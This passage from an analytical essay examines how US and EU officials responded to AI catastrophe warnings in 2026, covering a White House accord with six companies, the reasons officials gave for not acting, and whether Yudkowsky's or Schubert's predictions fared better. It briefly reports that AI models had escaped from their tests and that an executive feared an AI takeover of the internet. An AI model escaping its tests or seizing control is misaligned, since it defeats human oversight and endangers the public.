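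On December 3 the White House set the accord's first deadlines. According to Reuters, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

The next day, the Associated Press reported that the leading ideas in Congress included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Members had not decided whether a federal law should override state laws, or whether to create a new Senate committee on AI. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants mandatory audits, was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and states were passing their own laws.

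### The reasons officials gave

Officials who did not want to act, or could not, gave reasons that belong to different stages of response.

| Stage | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Does not know enough about AI | Representative Rosa DeLauro, who said she needed a "primer on AI" |
| Believing | People have predicted doom before and been wrong | Speaker Johnson, September 15 |
| Giving priority | Regulation would hand the lead to China | Speaker Johnson, September 13, and President Trump |
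| Acting | Too few working days, scattered committees, divided parties | Members who wanted a law but could not agree on one |

Johnson gave the most explicit reason for disbelief. Asked what Trump had meant by a hoax, he said that "we've all seen this movie before", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. He said the media regularly get excited about a catastrophe and everybody says that we will all be dead in ten years. This argument from past false alarms can justify a low prior but not a refusal to revise it. He was also denying a specific prediction, and many people who expect AI to transform society soon would agree that we will probably not all be dead in ten years.

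Trump's disbelief was also narrower than the word "hoax" suggests. He rejects the idea that people could lose control of AI, but he does not seem to think that AI is weak or that progress is slow. On the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he has repeatedly described AI as a contest that the country must win. In his posts he put the idea of losing control in the same class as climate change, the investigation into Russian interference and his own impeachments. These differ in how strange they sound, but his political opponents have pushed all of them, so distrust of opponents explains the list better than the absurdity heuristic does.

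He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but a warning against their own interest is a reason to take them more seriously. Sceptics suspected that the warnings were marketing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt. Share prices fell on September 14 at the prospect of slower building, which suggests that investors expected a slowdown to cost the industry money, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time.

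Officials can believe that AI is progressing rapidly and still make the argument about China. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, the country would lose the race and every American would be in danger. Someone who expects AI to decide the balance of power has more reason to want to win that race than someone who thinks AI is a passing fad, so campaigners who show officials evidence of faster progress may make some of them keener to compete. Supporters of a slowdown disagree with Johnson about whether China would overtake the United States, and about whether the two countries could agree to slow down together. Altman asked for the government's help with international coordination for this reason.

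Johnson gave his two reasons within three days of each other. He would still have the argument about China if he became convinced that the danger was real, and he could still say that he had seen this movie before if China fell far behind. So an official's stated reason is at best a rough guide to what would change their vote.

Members who wanted to act had difficulty because responsibility for AI is spread over committees that deal with national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and these rarely act together. Time was also short. Even if every member had fully accepted Amodei's warning on September 14, the House would have had only four days to act.

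### A European leader who accepted the forecast

In the European Union, by contrast, the most senior official accepted a forecast of fast progress, and experts told her she was wrong to. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU's budget that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that the Commission now expected it to do so in 2026.

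In November 2025 dozens of scientists signed an open letter asking her to retract the statement. When a researcher had asked the Commission for its evidence, it had cited, among other evidence, public remarks by Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. The scientists objected that these were marketing claims by people who profit when others believe them, and said the Commission should rely on independent research.

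"Approach human reasoning" has no agreed threshold, so nobody can score the forecast exactly. By the end of 2026 the forecast looked better than its critics had expected. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, although METR still found models poor at work that depends on judgment. The scientists could still be right that the Commission's evidence was weak. The source also matters because by September 2026 Huang was telling Trump on the phone that there was too much alarm about AI. An official who had relied on him in both years would have expected very capable AI and little danger from it.

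What leaders say about AI progress is evidently a poor guide to what their governments require. Von der Leyen's belief did not make European law stricter. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament approved it in 2024, a year before her speech. In November 2025, after the speech, the Commission proposed postponing the act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the postponement has since become law. These duties have little to do with superhuman reasoning, so the delay does not show that she was insincere. In the United States, officials spent the autumn of 2026 discussing human extinction but passed no federal law on advanced models.

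### Which prediction has fared better

In September 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies asked for a slowdown, and members of Congress discussed the end of humanity on television without obvious embarrassment. Yudkowsky had wrongly expected the heads of major research groups to be writing articles against alarmism even when AGI was nearly complete. The alarm also did not start with a film or concern a trivial danger.

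Yudkowsky was right that no warning would settle the argument. Models had escaped from their tests, more than 100 million people had seen an insider's resignation, and rival chief executives had publicly agreed with each other, yet within two days the president of the United States called the danger a hoax. Yudkowsky did allow that, very shortly before AGI arrived, the signs might become so blatant that people could talk about it freely. The autumn of 2026 will fit his account well if AGI turns out to be a year away. If it is decades away, he was wrong, because officials were already able to discuss it openly.

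Schubert predicted more accurately how people would react. The White House and six companies signed an accord three weeks after Coxon's resignation, whereas the American government took 28 months to enlarge its uranium programme after Einstein signed his letter. Anyone who assumed that politicians would ignore the subject until a disaster happened was too pessimistic. But Schubert also listed conditions that make people more likely to sleepwalk into disaster, and AI meets most of them.

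| Sleepwalking is more likely if | Schubert's example | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe arrives too fast | None given | Amodei feared a takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| People cannot clearly see whether it will happen | The 2008 financial crisis, possibly AGI | Trump and Huang rejected the warnings |
| Voters have more immediate concerns | Climate change | Voters ranked AI far below the economy |
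| Rivalry or free-riding prevents cooperation | The First World War, climate change | Companies compete with each other, and the United States with China |
| The problem is technically harder than people thought | None given | More powerful models are harder to oversee, according to Purser |

Schubert suspected that people expect sleepwalking about equally for every danger, when it is far more likely with some than with others. He listed AI among the dangers where it is more likely, so a failure to act on AI in time would not contradict him.

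So far Schubert has been more accurate about attention and Yudkowsky about agreement. Neither has been shown to be right about the outcome, because officials have paid attention but have not yet made much law. Nothing the federal government did in the autumn has ended the governance lag by the strict test described earlier. The accord would come closer to ending it if the auditors turn out to be independent and the companies act on what they find. Some binding rules exist elsewhere. The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a California law passed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

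If Amodei's estimate is right, the danger he described could arrive as early as March 12, 2027, about ten weeks after the new Congress meets. Few major laws pass that quickly. A law passed at the end of 2027 would come 15 months after the September warnings. By then, METR's time horizons would be about 4 times as long as in September 2026 at the slower doubling time of seven months, and about 18 times as long at the faster one.
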